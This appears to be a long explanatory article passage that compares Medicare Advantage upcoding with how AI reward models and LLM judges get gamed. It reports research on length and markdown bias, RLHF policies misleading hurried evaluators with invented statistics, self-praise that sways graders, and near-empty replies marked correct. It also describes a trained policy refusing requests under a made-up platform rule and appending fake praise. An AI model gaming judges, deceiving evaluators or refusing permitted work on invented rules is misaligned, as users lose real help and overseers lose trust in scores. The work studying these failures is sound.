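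CMS took a different approach with V28, a new version of the risk model that it phased in from 2024 to 2026. It identified diagnoses that insurers recorded much more often than doctors in traditional Medicare did, and either removed them from the model or changed how it paid for them. CMS removed angina, for example, which is chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart. The 20% of insurers' contracts with the most intensive coding had recorded angina 2.5 times as often as traditional Medicare did for similar people. Insurers can still record angina, but it no longer increases their payments.

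CMS kept diabetes in the model but stopped paying more for complications. MedPAC had found that insurers recorded uncomplicated diabetes less often than traditional Medicare did, and diabetes with complications far more often. Diagnosing complications leaves plenty of room for judgement, because diabetes may not be the cause of an older diabetic's poor kidneys or numb feet. Under the previous model, V24, uncomplicated diabetes added 0.105 to the risk score of a typical older member living at home, and diabetes with complications added 0.302. V28 adds 0.166 in either case.

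An insurer that records a complication therefore gains nothing on the diabetes payment, however loosely CMS defines a complication, and no auditor has to decide whether diabetes caused the numb feet. The FBI made a similar change when it stopped distinguishing larcenies above and below $50. Both changes also lose information. Medicare now pays too little for people with severe diabetes and too much for those with mild diabetes, which gives insurers a reason to attract the mild cases. An insurer still gains by recording diabetes in somebody who had no such diagnosis, though a blood test makes the presence of diabetes easier to check than its severity.

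MedPAC calculated 2024 risk scores under both models and estimated coding intensity at about 18 per cent under the old categories (V24) and about 9 per cent under the new ones (V28). Both estimates use the same year's records, so better behaviour by insurers can't explain the gap. But insurers had recorded those diagnoses in 2023, when two-thirds of the next year's payment still depended on V24, and had barely begun to adapt to V28.

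Insurers have adapted before. An earlier model, phased in between 2014 and 2016, also removed heavily coded diagnoses and reduced coding intensity by about 2.5 percentage points. In MedPAC's figures, coding added 2 per cent to payments in 2016 and 2017, after the standard cut, and 10 per cent by 2022. In *The Game(ing) isn’t Over*, Correa and Patil expect coding to rise again because insurers still earn more for members who look sicker on paper. When one diagnosis stops raising payments, insurers can look for others that still do. Correa and Patil also note that companies already sell training, coding manuals and artificial intelligence software for V28.

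V28 also reduced payments to some insurers that had coded only slightly more than traditional Medicare. MedPAC grouped organisations by their coding intensity under the old model and estimated how much V28 lowered it:

| Coding intensity under V24 | Average change under V28, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| More than 10% below traditional Medicare | +0.3 |
| 0 to 10% below | −1.6 |
| 0 to 5% above | −7.9 |
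| 5 to 10% above | −5.0 |
| 10 to 15% above | −5.5 |
| 15 to 20% above | −8.5 |
| 20 to 25% above | −11.5 |
| More than 25% above | −23.3 |

The organisations that coded most heavily lost most under V28, and MedPAC considers the model well targeted. Yet organisations whose coding was within 5 per cent of traditional Medicare lost more than those 10 to 15 per cent above it. Three organisations that were between 14.5 and 14.9 per cent above traditional Medicare under V24 were 8.6, 0.5 and 11.8 per cent above it under V28. The complaint that V28 penalised insurers that had not upcoded therefore has some merit. When CMS stops paying for a diagnosis, it stops paying for the genuine cases too, so an insurer with many of them loses revenue even if it coded honestly.

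### What the extra payments consist of

In March 2026 MedPAC projected that Medicare would spend $76 billion, or 14 per cent, more on Medicare Advantage members that year than the same people would have cost in traditional Medicare. Coding intensity accounts for $22 billion of this. MedPAC expected insurers' risk scores to be about 10 per cent higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare, and about 4 per cent higher after the standard cut to the scores.

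Most of the rest, $57 billion, comes from favourable selection, which means that the people who join Medicare Advantage tend to cost less than their risk scores predict. Two men with the same diagnoses may differ in how readily they go to a doctor, for instance, and the one who goes less often may be more willing to accept an insurer's restrictions. This would raise payments even if every diagnosis were correct and complete. (The two amounts add up to slightly more than $76 billion because, before either effect, payments would have been about $3 billion lower than in traditional Medicare.)

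The coding figure is uncertain. MedPAC assumes that groups with the same mix of age, sex, Medicaid status and institutional residence are equally sick on average, so it attributes any remaining gap in risk scores to coding. If Medicare Advantage members are sicker than these characteristics suggest, the estimate is too high. A study by Oseran and colleagues (2025), which MedPAC cites, used laboratory data to check several conditions directly. Diabetes was more common in Medicare Advantage, but obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and chronic kidney disease were not. MedPAC has also revised its projections heavily. In 2025 it expected coding intensity of about 16 per cent for that year, but a year later it put the figure at about 12 per cent, mainly because V28 had a larger effect than it had assumed and coding had grown more slowly.

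Critics of the comparison have objected that CMS's spending forecasts for traditional Medicare include people who have only hospital cover and so couldn't join Medicare Advantage. MedPAC checked this using the actual spending of people who could have joined. The two methods agreed to within one percentage point in every year from 2016 to 2023 except the pandemic years of 2020 and 2021. Insurers' trade groups also defend the programme as better care at lower cost, as TechTarget's *Insurers get a 2.48% MA pay bump after close call* reports they did in response to the 2027 payment rates. They may be right about insurers' own costs, since MedPAC estimates that insurers provide care for 15 to 18 per cent less than traditional Medicare would, but Medicare's payments to insurers do not fall to match.

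MedPAC attributes coding intensity to more complete documentation, fraudulent diagnoses and other causes, and says the available data often do not allow it to separate them, so the $22 billion should not be read as the proceeds of fraud. Audits instead check whether the medical record supports a diagnosis. A supported diagnosis can still add to coding intensity if a doctor in traditional Medicare would not have reported it, while unsupported diagnoses may add nothing if they are equally common in both programmes.

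The audits have not been much of a deterrent either. CMS recovered only $13.7 million from its audits of 37 contracts for 2007, although most had overpayment rates well over 10 per cent, and it audited no contracts for the next three years. In 2025 it announced that it would audit every contract, but that September a federal court struck down the rule that let CMS apply a sample's error rate to the whole contract. CMS has appealed.

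### The 2027 decision on chart reviews

In January 2026 CMS proposed to stop counting diagnoses from unlinked chart reviews. Unlike a linked review, an unlinked one doesn't identify the encounter record (the insurer's report of a particular visit or service) to which the added diagnosis belongs. CMS therefore can't tell which service produced the diagnosis, or whether any service did. It had relied on insurers to submit only eligible diagnoses this way.

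Most commenters opposed a complete ban. They argued that technical problems can prevent an insurer from linking a valid diagnosis, that smaller and regional insurers would suffer most, and that there was too little time to prepare. CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026), published on 6 April, excluded diagnoses from unlinked reviews except for members who were with a different Medicare Advantage organisation the year before, because the new insurer may have no access to the old one's visit records. The exception does not cover members who arrive from traditional Medicare. CMS also exempted PACE, a separate programme for frail older people, for 2027. It refused a delay and told insurers that they could still submit a missing diagnosis by reporting the visit itself or linking the review to it.

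CMS estimated in its fact sheet, *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026), that the exclusion would lower payments by 1.53 per cent, or by 1.78 per cent without the exception for people who switch. Other changes more than offset this, so payments were to rise by 2.48 per cent overall, or more than $13 billion. CMS dropped its plan to update the risk model with newer data and kept V28, to give insurers more time to adjust.

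The actual saving depends on how many unlinked reviews insurers can turn into linked ones. In a February letter to CMS, MedPAC (2026) predicted that insurers would be able to link most of them. It had compared unlinked reviews from 2023 with insurers' visit records and found that 80 per cent had a match for the same person on the same dates. But CMS found that about 85 per cent of the 88.8 million unlinked reviews submitted that year matched no visit. CMS allowed the dates to differ by up to three days, but it also required the same billing provider, and that requirement probably explains much of the disagreement. If a member saw an eye doctor on the date a review gives for a heart diagnosis, MedPAC's method could count that visit as a match when CMS's would not.

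The new rule thus creates its own boundary, between linked and unlinked reviews, and its savings will depend on what CMS accepts as a link. In April CMS said it would issue the technical details later. Insurers can also still use health risk assessments and linked reviews, which made up more than half of all chart reviews in 2023. MedPAC wants CMS to consider excluding linked reviews as well, and has recommended since 2016 that diagnoses found only in assessments should not count. The No UPCODE Act, a Senate bill introduced in March 2025, would exclude diagnoses from assessments and from both kinds of chart review. Patil and Graham report an official estimate that the bill would save $124 billion over ten years.

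## Longer and better-formatted answers win higher scores, from 2020

Complete answers are usually longer than incomplete ones. An answer that does all three things the ibuprofen rubric rewards will probably be longer than one that does only the first, and a person comparing the two has good reason to pick the longer one. A judge trained on many such choices can learn to associate length with quality.

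Developers call this kind of judge a reward model. It learns from pairs of answers in which somebody has marked the better one, and it gives each new answer a single score. The pairs don't record whether people chose a longer answer for its length or its content. As long as writers lengthen answers only when they have more to say, both explanations predict the same choices. The predictions differ once training rewards a policy for a high score, because the policy can then raise its score by adding a paragraph on the history of painkillers.

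The original link between length and preference can be weak. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Findeis and colleagues that always choosing the longer answer matches about 57 per cent of the human votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. That is not much better than chance. But training compares answers many thousands of times, and adding words is easy, so a small advantage can add up. When Stiennon and colleagues trained models on human feedback to summarise text in 2020, the summaries grew longer than those of the starting model, and people's preference for them shrank once the researchers allowed for length.

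### Tests of padding and a correction for length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues studied answer length in training from human feedback. According to Lamparth and colleagues, they found that people disproportionately chose longer answers, that policies learned to write longer answers, and that this could inflate benchmark scores. Singhal and colleagues also tried subtracting a length penalty from the reward.

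Another test that year, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), involved no training. The researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had OpenAI's GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list before the original, so that the new answer made every point twice. A judge failed if it rated this answer above the original. All the judges failed some of the time, though GPT-4 did much better than the others. They correctly declared a tie between two identical answers, so the repetition misled them only when the wording changed. In experiments for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, also rated debaters more highly as their arguments grew from 100 words to 300.

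Dubois and colleagues proposed a statistical correction in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answer with a baseline model's answer to the same instruction. The model's score is its win rate, or the share of comparisons it wins, and a developer could raise it by making the answers longer. As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes the correction, it starts by fitting a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting a yes or no, to the judge's verdicts on each model. In simplified form:

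$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta + \varphi\, d + \gamma_x$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer to the baseline's, $\theta$ is the model's general advantage, $d$ is how much longer its answer is, and $\gamma_x$ is the effect of the instruction. The regression estimates $\varphi$, the judge's response to extra length. Recalculating every probability with $d$ set to zero, as if both answers were equally long, and averaging the results gives the length-controlled win rate.

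Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline but its answers are 100 words longer, and $\varphi$ is 0.5 per 100 words. The judge will prefer its answers 62 per cent of the time. Setting $d$ to zero lowers the win rate to 50 per cent, which is correct for two equally good models.

The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval's results and those of Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98, according to *RainbowPO*. The judge had apparently been giving length more weight than human voters did. But the voters are an imperfect standard too, since controlling for length also substantially reorders the models on Chatbot Arena. The regression also can't distinguish padding from content. If a model's longer answers win because they explain more, $\varphi$ will absorb part of that advantage and the correction will remove it, much as Medicare's V28 model stopped paying for genuine angina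 along with the doubtful cases. Later work showed that such benchmarks have weaknesses besides length, since a model could score highly by giving the same uninformative answer to every prompt.

### Five judges compared

To measure a bias, a researcher has to change the suspect feature while keeping the quality of the answer the same. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, use this condition to separate bias from error. A judge is biased if it ranks an answer higher because the headings are in bold. If it misses a false statement because it doesn't know the subject, it has made an error that removing the bold type won't fix.

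Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared five judges using pairs of answers that differed, as far as possible, in one feature. He ran the tests between April and June 2025, so the judges are well behind the current models. For each feature he calculated a score:

$$b = P(\text{judge prefers the answer with the feature}) - P(\text{judge prefers the other answer})$$

If a judge chooses the formatted answer in 80 of 100 comparisons, chooses the plain one in 10 and declares 10 ties, its formatting score is 0.70. The score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no overall preference.

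To test formatting, Soumik paired plain prose with the same content in markdown, a simple markup for headings, bullet points and bold type. He showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. To test length, he paired short answers, averaging 64 words, with expanded versions, averaging 178 words, that were supposed to add no facts. He tested for position bias by showing the same answer twice and counting how often the judge preferred the first copy. In a further 25 pairs, he matched a thorough reply of about 485 words with the same reply cut to about 40 per cent of its length.

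| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer | Share choosing the complete answer over the cut one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 | 0.96 |

Position bias was at most 0.04 for every judge. Formatting bias was much larger, ranging from 0.10 to 0.76. Soumik calls it the dominant bias, although Llama's preference for length was slightly stronger.

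Formatting can also make an answer easier to read, so a preference for it may be reasonable. Soumik and a volunteer therefore compared 30 of the pairs themselves. They chose markdown 57 per cent of the time, while four of the judges chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 53 per cent. Two people are too few to establish what readers want, especially as these two agreed on only 53 per cent of the pairs. The preference for markdown also varied by subject. Claude Sonnet 4 always chose it for mathematics but showed no net preference in creative writing, where headings and bullet points are less useful.

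Three judges clearly favoured longer answers. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter ones, but its score of −0.12 reflects a net difference of only six pairs out of 50 and could be chance. The length test was also flawed, because the "expanded" answer came out shorter than the original in 16 of the 50 pairs. Soumik scored the pairs by actual length, which measures a preference for length but not necessarily for padding. The test with cut answers is easier to interpret, and all five judges nearly always recognised the complete reply.

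Soumik then tested several changes to the judging procedure by measuring how often each judge agreed with human verdicts on 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench. One change was to ask twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, and record a tie if the verdicts differed. Another made the judge reason step by step first, and a third added a rubric of five general criteria, such as accuracy and completeness. Together, the three changes raised agreement from 58.0 to 69.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 63.5 to 71.0 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Llama's gain of 4.5 points was less certain, and agreement barely changed for the other two judges.

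The rubric alone changed agreement only slightly, by −1.0 to +2.2 points, and none of these differences was statistically significant. But its criteria were the same for every question, so this result is weak evidence about rubrics that list what a particular answer should contain.

Some corrections made judges less accurate on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. Asking twice cut GPT-4o's agreement with the correct verdict from 73.4 to 62.3 per cent, because it turned some correct verdicts into ties. Ties did less damage on MT-Bench, where people had called about a quarter of the pairs ties. All three changes together cut Llama's agreement on LLMBar from 66.5 to 53.5 per cent, but step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 74.0 to 87.0 per cent.

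Instructing judges to reason also weakened the preference for markdown in some of them. Claude Sonnet 4's markdown score, for example, fell from 0.68 to 0.49. But under the same instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's length score rose from −0.12 to 0.06, and GPT-4o's rose from −0.04 to 0.26. The combined procedure that brought Gemini 2.5 Flash closest to the human verdicts raised its length score from 0.24 to 0.36. With 50 pairs per judge, the smaller changes may be noise. A judge that agrees more with people isn't necessarily less biased, since people tend to choose longer answers too.

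### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Soumik's judges scored existing answers, but in training, a correction also changes which answers the policy writes. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, first released in May 2026, Lamparth and colleagues argue that correcting a reward for one bias can shift the pressure of training to another, much as Correa and Patil expect insurers to look for other diagnoses. This can happen without the policy searching for another bias. If the reward already favours both length and confident wording, removing the advantage for length leaves confident wording as one of the remaining ways to score well.

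They show how this works in a simplified model in which the reward is the sum of an answer's length, its expressed confidence and its true quality. The correction removes length from the sum. Compared with training on the uncorrected reward, the averages then change as follows:

$$\Delta\,\text{confidence} = -\frac{\operatorname{cov}(\text{length},\ \text{confidence})}{\beta} \qquad \Delta\,\text{quality} = -\frac{\operatorname{cov}(\text{length},\ \text{quality})}{\beta}$$

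Each covariance is positive if the two features tend to rise together in the policy's answers before training, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to its original behaviour. If the policy hedges more in its longer answers, the first covariance is negative and the correction makes the policy more confident. If its longer answers are also better, the correction lowers quality.

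Developers usually test a correction on a fixed collection of answers, often written by other models, which may not have the same covariances. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test can't show whether the correction will work, even if it includes the true quality of every answer. They construct four starting policies for which the reward, the correction and all the test results are identical. After training, two of the policies improve and two get worse, and in each pair one policy also changes in how much confidence it expresses. To tell these outcomes apart, a developer has to examine what the trained policy writes, including features that the correction did not target.

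They also ran the experiment on a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. An existing reward model scored its answers, and the researchers subtracted a penalty for every token (a word or part of a word):

$$\text{reward} = \text{reward model's score} - \lambda \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

They trained four policies with $\lambda$ at each of 0, 4 and 8, from different random starting points, for 600 steps. They then asked each trained policy 1,000 trivia questions, requesting its best guess and the probability that the guess was right.

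| | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on a multiple-choice test | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. With the larger penalty, answers became shorter, as intended, but the policy got more trivia questions wrong. Its stated confidence rose slightly and distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well. None of this happened in training without the penalty, so the penalty is the likely cause. A developer who checked only length and the multiple-choice test would have missed these problems.

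The evidence that pressure moved specifically to confidence is weaker. Between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 8$, stated confidence rose by 4 percentage points while trivia accuracy fell by 15, so most of the extra calibration error comes from wrong answers. The penalty may have directly made the policy's answers worse without a matching drop in confidence. Lamparth and colleagues favour substitution because other studies have found that reward models give higher scores to confident wording and can mark down a correct answer that hedges. A policy under pressure to be brief could cut its hedges and lose little reward. But they did not test whether the reward depended more on confidence after the penalty, or whether the policies had begun to refuse questions.

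The size of the harm is also uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for trivia accuracy at $\lambda = 8$ runs from 0.29 to 0.52, and most effects at $\lambda = 4$ were too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment covered one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and a single language model graded the trivia answers. The researchers also measured sycophancy as how often a policy abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, and found no clear change.

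In earlier work, Miao and colleagues retested Singhal and colleagues' length penalty on three other models. GPT-4 still judged that the answers were getting worse late in training, and the remaining fault was that the policies refused too much. Miao and colleagues gave examples of these refusals but did not compare the policies with ones trained without the penalty, so they couldn't show that the penalty had caused the refusals.

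Lamparth and colleagues next tested two published length corrections without training a policy. They had a small model generate 64 answers to each prompt, then took the answer that each of five reward models scored highest. The first correction fits a curve to score against length across all the answers, then subtracts it from the scores. On AlpacaEval's prompts, this reduced the average size of the overall correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But the selection is between answers to the same prompt, and among those the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

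The two figures can differ because some prompts call for longer answers than others. A curve fitted across all prompts partly reflects those differences, so subtracting it can give the wrong adjustment within a single prompt. With this correction, two of the reward models picked slightly worse answers than before, two picked slightly better ones, and one hardly changed. Quality was measured by a length-controlled win rate, which can itself shift with length. The second correction, developed earlier by several of the same researchers, removes a pattern associated with length from the reward model's internal calculations. It improved the choices of four reward models and worsened those of the fifth.

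Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. Twelve showed that the trained policy had improved but did not report whether other biases had grown. It is therefore unclear how common substitution is.

### When length is a sign of completeness

The second equation above also gives a way to decide when length deserves credit. Length is a legitimate sign of quality when a policy's longer answers do more of what the reader asked for, which depends on the question as well as the policy. A longer answer helps somebody who asks how to appeal against a benefits decision, because they need the deadline, the form and the grounds, but it doesn't help somebody who asks for the boiling point of water and needs a number.

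Correcting for length regardless of the question can remove useful content. Lamparth and colleagues report that Bu and colleagues examined two ways of making reward models less sensitive to length. Both made the models less accurate at predicting human preferences and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where people had preferred the longer answer. Lamparth and colleagues also cite Hu and colleagues, who found that part of the link between length and reward comes from the information in the extra words.

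A judge that favoured brevity could also reward flattery by accident. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to people describing personal disputes in which Reddit users had judged them at fault. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for the model and the post. The data can't show why, but telling people they behaved badly probably takes more explanation than telling them they were right.

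A developer can avoid some of these problems by rewarding specific content, as the ibuprofen rubric does, instead of adjusting for length. Answers may still get longer under such a rubric, because each required item takes words, and the judge may score a fluent but false explanation as highly as a true one.

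## Persuasive wrong answers, from 2024

A wrong answer can win credit without being longer than a right one. Suppose the policy tells the woman on blood-pressure tablets that ibuprofen is perfectly safe for her. It might add a plausible but false reason, such as that the two drugs act on different organs. A judge that accepts this reason has failed to check a fact. The policy might instead claim that a pharmacist has checked the advice, and a judge swayed by this has given weight to a claim it cannot check. Or the policy might give no advice and only promise a full explanation of the risks. A judge that credits the promise has missed that there is no answer. These failures may need different fixes, although a single reply can exploit all of them.

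### False reasons and hurried evaluators

People accept false reasons too, and reward models learn from people's choices. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model better at its task or only better at winning human approval. They trained small models on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a given problem.

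For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for the programming task. Instead, they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests in the dataset, because their evaluators usually tried a program on two or three simple tests. This rule matched the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators matched one another.

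Wen and colleagues then hired 35 people to check the reading answers and ten students to check the programs. Each task had 250 questions. Evaluators had three minutes per reading answer, far too little time to read the whole passage, and ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Reading, reward from verdicts on arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | Programming |
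|---|---|---|---|
| Change in answers approved, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after training | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The policies' answers were hardly more correct after training than before. In one of the reading experiments, the evaluators did worse than random guessing. They did not seem to be trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes either way and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

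The evaluators' comments help explain the change. Before training, the reading model's responses often began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which helped evaluators spot the wrong ones. After training, its responses kept to one line of argument, supported by invented statistics or selective quotation. The wrong programs became more tangled and harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed every one of those tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and their wrong ones misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward caused the change.

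But the experiment may be weak evidence about ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result, because the bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one experiment, they found no support for the original claims. They do not dispute that rewarding human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. The bugs also don't change how the evaluators responded to the answers they saw, so the error rates are still some evidence that hurried people accept well-argued wrong answers. It is still unclear how often ordinary training produces such answers.

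### Answers that vouch for themselves

Mathematics is a good place to test self-praise because an author's praise doesn't make a solution more correct. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write deliberately incorrect solutions to questions from six mathematics benchmarks. They then added sentences in one of seven rhetorical styles, such as claiming an expert's approval, flattering the judge or suggesting that the judge had approved similar work before, without changing the mathematics. Fourteen judges marked the solutions from 0 to 5.

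All 14 judges gave higher marks for at least some kinds of persuasion. Appeals to the judge's past decisions had the strongest effect. They raised the average mark in 22 of the 24 combinations of judge and benchmark that the researchers analysed in detail. Where they worked, the increase averaged 3.55 per cent and was 8 per cent at most. Pleas for pity raised the average mark in only seven combinations and sometimes lowered it. Larger judges were not much more resistant, and instructions designed to counter the persuasion removed only part of the effect.

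These changes are small. On one benchmark, the appeal to past decisions moved the average mark from a large judge, Qwen2.5-72B, from 3.48 to 3.59. Yet even a tenth of a mark can matter in training. A common training algorithm, GRPO, compares a group of answers to the same prompt and rescales each reward $r_i$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The result, $A_i$, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the answer. Suppose a policy writes eight equally bad answers, and four of them contain a boast that raises their mark from 3.5 to 3.6. The mean is 3.55 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the boastful answers get +1 and the others get −1. These values would be the same if the judge had given the boastful answers 5 and the others 0. In practice the answers in a group also differ in quality, which weakens the boast's effect, but as with extra length,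 a small advantage can add up.

Developers may not be able to catch this by reading the judge's explanations. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave two judges pairs of answers with made-up labels for each answer's source or date. In pairs of explanatory answers, GPT-4o chose the first 72 per cent of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950, and 42 per cent of the time when the researchers swapped the dates. It chose the first 62 per cent of the time when the labels credited it to an expert and the second to an unknown source, and 44 per cent of the time when those labels were swapped. The labels were not part of the answers, and a judge could reasonably give some weight to an expert. But neither judge mentioned a label in any of its explanations, which instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

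Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, found that cues of confidence and wordiness could shift a judge's verdict even between identical summaries. They got steadier verdicts by having the judge first write notes on each criterion, citing passages from the source, and then score the summaries from those notes, which it could not change. This makes a boast less useful, because nothing in the source supports it.

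### Near-empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied a judge with a simpler job. It was given a question, the correct answer and the policy's reply, and only had to check whether the reply matched the answer. In one of their training runs, the policy's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. They were stock phrases that introduce a solution, with no solution after them, and the judge kept marking them correct.

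The researchers then tested a range of judges with ten near-empty replies to questions from five benchmarks. Some replies were introductory phrases, and others were a single punctuation mark or a blank space. Separately, they measured how well each judge agreed with people on 500 ordinary answers, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with people on ordinary answers | Near-empty replies marked correct, average | Highest rate for any reply on any benchmark |
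|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after the researchers' repair | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but it credited more than four times as many near-empty replies. It also did far worse than the 7B model from the same family, so a developer could make this problem worse by paying for a larger judge. (All these judges are now well out of date, and current ones may do better.)

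Having the judge reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably reduce errors. On a school arithmetic benchmark, it raised the 7B judge's average error on near-empty replies from 12.8 to 87.6 per cent. Hiding the question, so that the judge compared only the reply and the correct answer, cut the 72B judge's error on the same benchmark from 87.6 per cent to zero. Hiding the question helped much less on open-ended reasoning, where the judge often needs it to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

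The most effective fix was to retrain the judge. Zhao and colleagues had a model answer 20,000 questions and kept only the first sentence of each answer, which usually just introduced the solution. They labelled these sentences as failures and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The retrained judges rejected almost all the near-empty replies in the test, although none of the ten replies tested was in the added data. The retraining worked on a kind of fault the researchers already knew about. They suggest that phrases at the end of an answer, such as a claim to have checked the result, may need similar study.

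### Invented rules

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different judges work as a source of rewards for tasks without a correct answer, such as writing an essay. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, as the "gold-standard" judge for comparison. Like the panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used, it stands in for true quality but can be wrong.

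In the first of the experiment's three stages, gpt-oss-120b gave answers marks from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those marks, using about 164,000 examples. The "non-reasoning" judges learned to give a mark straight away. The "reasoning" judges learned to write out their working first, by imitating gpt-oss-120b's working as well as its marks. Further training then rewarded the reasoning judges for giving marks close to gpt-oss-120b's.

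Next, the researchers trained three small policies on about 117,000 other instructions, using the new judges' marks as rewards. They calculated each reward by averaging the possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, so a judge that put 60 per cent on a 7 and 40 per cent on an 8 returned a reward of 7.4. A slight shift in these probabilities could therefore change the reward. Finally, gpt-oss-120b marked the policies' answers to 1,000 instructions not used in their training.

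Training with non-reasoning judges led to ordinary reward hacking. Most of the policies eventually earned the top mark of 9 from the judge used to train them, while their marks from gpt-oss-120b fell. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b marks peaked higher and fell later, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall. A penalty for straying from the policy's original behaviour did not prevent it either.

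To a developer who had only the marks, the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters would have seemed to solve the problem. Both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b gave the policies higher marks as training went on, with slow gains until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 steps and fast gains after that.

When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B had stopped doing what users asked. When a user wanted at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, it refused and wrote that the platform's rules prohibited such writing. It added text to make the answer appear to have ended, followed by what looked like someone else's assessment praising the refusal. It also made up a rule that prohibited exactly what the user had requested. The researchers found the same strategy throughout the more than 100 answers they inspected.

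The reply combines a false reason with self-praise and contains nothing useful to the user. In the reasoning that the researchers published for this example, gpt-oss-120b treated the invented rule as real, concluded that the refusal was correct and settled on a score of 9. Its instructions already told it to give a very low score to any answer crafted to win a high one, and they showed where the answer began and ended. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target this behaviour, but gpt-oss-120b still missed it.

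The parallel with crime records is weak here. A Washington officer could stretch "endangerment with a firearm" to cover a shooting that belonged in another category, but he couldn't add an offence to the criminal code and have a reviewer apply it. The policy in effect did the equivalent with its made-up rule, because the judge read that rule in the same text as the answer it was marking.

The strategy also worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the training. With GPT-4.1 judging Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark like AlpacaEval, the Llama policy scored 89.6 per cent in creative writing, against 92.4 for OpenAI's o3 and 85.2 for Google's Gemini 2.5, both far larger models. These scores include a correction meant to remove the advantage of stylistic features such as length. Without it, the Llama policy still scored 85.6 per cent. It scored only 39.1 per cent on the benchmark's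 harder technical questions.

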